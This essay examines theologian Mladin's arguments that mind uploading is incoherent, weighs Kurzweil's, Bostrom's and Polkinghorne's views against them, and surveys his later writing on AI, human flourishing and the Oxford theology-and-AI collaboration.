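Mladin calls griefbots the preview and mind uploading the main event. Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described scanning the brain's web of connections and rebuilding it in an artificial system, which in his account should carry over the person's memories and personality. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machines that can simulate conscious minds by the 2040s, and has suggested bringing back his own father as an avatar. Both men are heroes of transhumanism, a movement that seeks to use technology to enhance humans and overcome their biological limits. Mladin traces the movement's low opinion of the body to Plato, the Gnostics (ancient religious groups who thought matter corrupt) and Descartes.

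In his summary, Mladin calls mind uploading "incoherent on both scientific and philosophical grounds". This is a much stronger claim than calling it very difficult, because no technology could ever achieve something incoherent, such as making a square circle.

Mladin begins by claiming that the mind is not only the brain. Brain chemicals such as serotonin change how readily neurons fire, so a neuron is more than an on-off switch. He quotes Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of science and religion, who says that spontaneous activity makes up almost 95% of what the brain does and that nobody knows why. The gut has its own nervous system, which bacteria influence. A full model of a human mind would have to include all of this. He adds that no description of neurons, however complete, captures what it is like to feel pain or see a colour.

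Most of this concerns how much an uploader would have to copy. Serotonin and gut bacteria are physical, so someone who thinks the mind is physical can add them to the list. The point about pain goes deeper, because if experience is something more than physical processes, a perfect copy of those processes might feel nothing. But Mladin himself says that the nature of consciousness is a mystery, and that is no basis for concluding either that uploading is impossible or that it would work.

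He points out that the brain has over 80 billion neurons, each of which can connect to several thousand others, and says that simulating the whole nervous system "seems insurmountable". In October 2024, after he made this argument, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry that Mladin mentions, which supports his point about what a map of connections lacks. But the fly map makes "insurmountable" look like a risky forecast, because the remaining obstacles are scale and measurement, and those tend to shrink.

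### Bodies, relationships and patterns

Mladin next argues that a person's identity depends on more than the mind. He cites research on infants, whose sense of self forms through the people who care for them, and on trauma, which has lasting effects on the body. He also draws on embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on having a body. For instance, people speak of a "warm welcome" because they have felt warmth.

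But a thing can shape a person without being part of that person. A mother may have done more than anyone to make her daughter who she is, but the daughter doesn't stop being herself when her mother dies. Mladin quotes a definition in which the body plays a "causal or physically constitutive role" in thought, and these two roles have different implications for uploading. If the body only causes mental states, an uploader can hope to copy the results from the brain, but if the body is part of what those states consist of, copying the brain will never be enough. Most of Mladin's evidence supports only the causal role.

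Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher, has a reply even to the stronger reading. He argues that an upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations as a natural one, so it would matter little whether a person runs on a silicon chip or on the "grey, cheesy lump" inside the skull, provided that both are conscious. Mladin, who quotes this from Herzfeld's book, answers that simulated touch would probably not satisfy anyone, and he repeats the physicist Michio Kaku's warning that a brain without a body might go mad. Kaku's warning doesn't apply to an upload that has a simulated body, and unsatisfying touch would make uploading undesirable but not impossible. The weak point in Bostrom's reply is that he assumes a silicon copy would be conscious, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

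Kurzweil replies that a person was never a particular set of molecules. The body replaces its molecules all the time, so he compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream". If the pattern survives the replacement of molecules, perhaps it could also survive a change from cells to silicon. Mladin responds that a pattern presupposes a mind able to discern it, and asks whose mind could hold the pattern of a whole human being. A believer will find this suggestive, but patterns can presumably exist without a mind to discern them, as the six-sided shape of snowflakes did before anyone looked at one.

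Kurzweil himself raises a better and more direct objection to uploading than anything about the gut when he asks what happens if someone copies the pattern. Suppose a scanner records a man's brain without harming him, and the upload starts up while he is still in the chair. There are now two of them, and if the man dies the next day, it is hard to see how the upload's survival helps him. Mladin notes that philosophers and novelists have worried about this, and he doubts that an upload would feel the copied memories to be its own, but he doesn't develop the objection.

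### Two kinds of resurrection

Mladin sees mind uploading as a technological version of the Christian hope of resurrection. Christians and transhumanists both want release from a body that decays, but transhumanists mean to achieve it themselves rather than receive it from God, as Christians expect to. Christians understand death above all as separation from God, which no computer could mend, whereas transhumanists see it as a physical problem. Christians also understand eternal life as a better kind of life, not just an endless one. They expect to live it in a body, and Mladin points out that the risen Jesus kept his scars.

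These contrasts show that uploading wouldn't give Christians what they hope for, but a transhumanist who doesn't believe in God or sin has little reason here to stop pursuing it.

They also leave Mladin needing to explain how a person could survive death at all. Surprisingly, he quotes with approval the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, who took the soul to be the "almost infinitely complex, dynamic, information-bearing pattern" that organises a body's matter. Mladin correctly notes that this agrees with Kurzweil's account of the self, but the agreement weakens Mladin's own case. If a person is a pattern that matter carries, and God can give that pattern a new body, then moving a person from one set of materials to another makes sense. The problem of copies also returns, since an all-powerful God could presumably give the same pattern two bodies.

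Mladin can partly defend his position. Polkinghorne's pattern belongs to the whole body, so a scan of the brain alone would miss much of it, and a Christian can add that God would not make a second copy. But both answers concede that the self could be transferred, and dispute only how much has to be transferred and who can be trusted to do it.

Mladin later argues that because human beings are bound up with all other living things, uploading one person would mean uploading the whole cosmos, which only God, pictured as a kind of super-computer, could do. But if everything a person is connected to were part of her, the death of a distant tree would make her a different person, which is implausible. And if God could upload a person, uploading isn't incoherent. Mladin's arguments support the more modest conclusion that uploading is far beyond present technology. They also show that nobody knows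 whether the result would be conscious or would be the same person, and these are reasons enough not to risk one's life on it.

The report's conclusion is gentler than the rest of its argument. Mladin says there that transhumanism is hubristic but that no one should dismiss it out of hand, because it expresses a longing for eternity that God has put in human hearts.

### Later writing and the Oxford Collaboration

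Mladin has published less on AI since then, mostly in short pieces. A week after the report, he released a Theos video reviewing two films and a *Black Mirror* episode about simulated or uploaded people. In February 2025, The Economist quoted him in an investigation of FaithTok, the religious side of TikTok (Theos, 2025). Praxis lists his current interests as technology ethics, AI and the theology of culture. He was already teaching at St Mellitus when *AI and the Afterlife* appeared.

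His most substantial later piece is *Am I a project or a person?*, which was online at Seen & Unseen by October 2025. It starts from an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked about people gradually turning into cyborgs, replied, "What's wrong with that?" Mladin argues that Hinton's reply rests on a misunderstanding of human flourishing. For Aristotle, flourishing meant fulfilling human nature through virtue, and for Aquinas it meant communion with God. Mladin thinks Silicon Valley has turned it into an endless expansion of choices, abilities and lifespan. He holds that human limits are "gifts to be honoured" and that vulnerability is a condition of faith, hope and love.

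He also calls modern medicine a huge blessing for curing diseases that used to kill, so he can't mean that every limit is a gift. He says disease disfigures human life, but ageing does too, and he gives no test for telling the two apart. Readers would want such a test all the more if the line between healing and enhancement blurs, as he expects. The article is also less accommodating of secular views than *Data and Dignity*, where he hoped for overlap with them. He now writes that "only" engagement with Christian anthropology can resolve the crisis.

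Mladin is a member of the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), which brings theologians together with engineers and business leaders. The University of Oxford's *Faith meets code*, an April 2026 comment on the project's work, argues that differences between religious and secular views are real and should be discussed openly, and warns that common ground "must be found rather than assumed". OCTAI has also written a professional oath for people who work on AI, the *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*, which lists Mladin among the workshop participants but not in the core team. In November 2025, his Seen & Unseen profile still listed him as a Senior Researcher at Theos.

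He has written very little about the risk of losing control of advanced AI systems. In *AI and the Afterlife* he mentions a superintelligence that might "go rogue", but only as one reason transhumanists give for upgrading humans. The Seen & Unseen article again mentions "rogue AIs" as part of the sales pitch for enhancement. He doesn't say in either piece how likely he thinks this is. He did expect people to work alongside increasingly autonomous AI agents before long. He saw that this raises hard questions about who is responsible for what the agents do, but left those questions outside the report's scope.

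Mladin's position on AI consciousness is mostly implicit. He thinks that simulations of people have no soul and can't love, so he presumably doesn't think they are conscious, but he offers no separate argument about AI systems in general. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, a companion to the oath, states more explicitly that intelligence doesn't give artificial systems "equality of moral worth with humans". The letter is a collective statement, and Mladin's part in the workshops doesn't establish that this is his own view.
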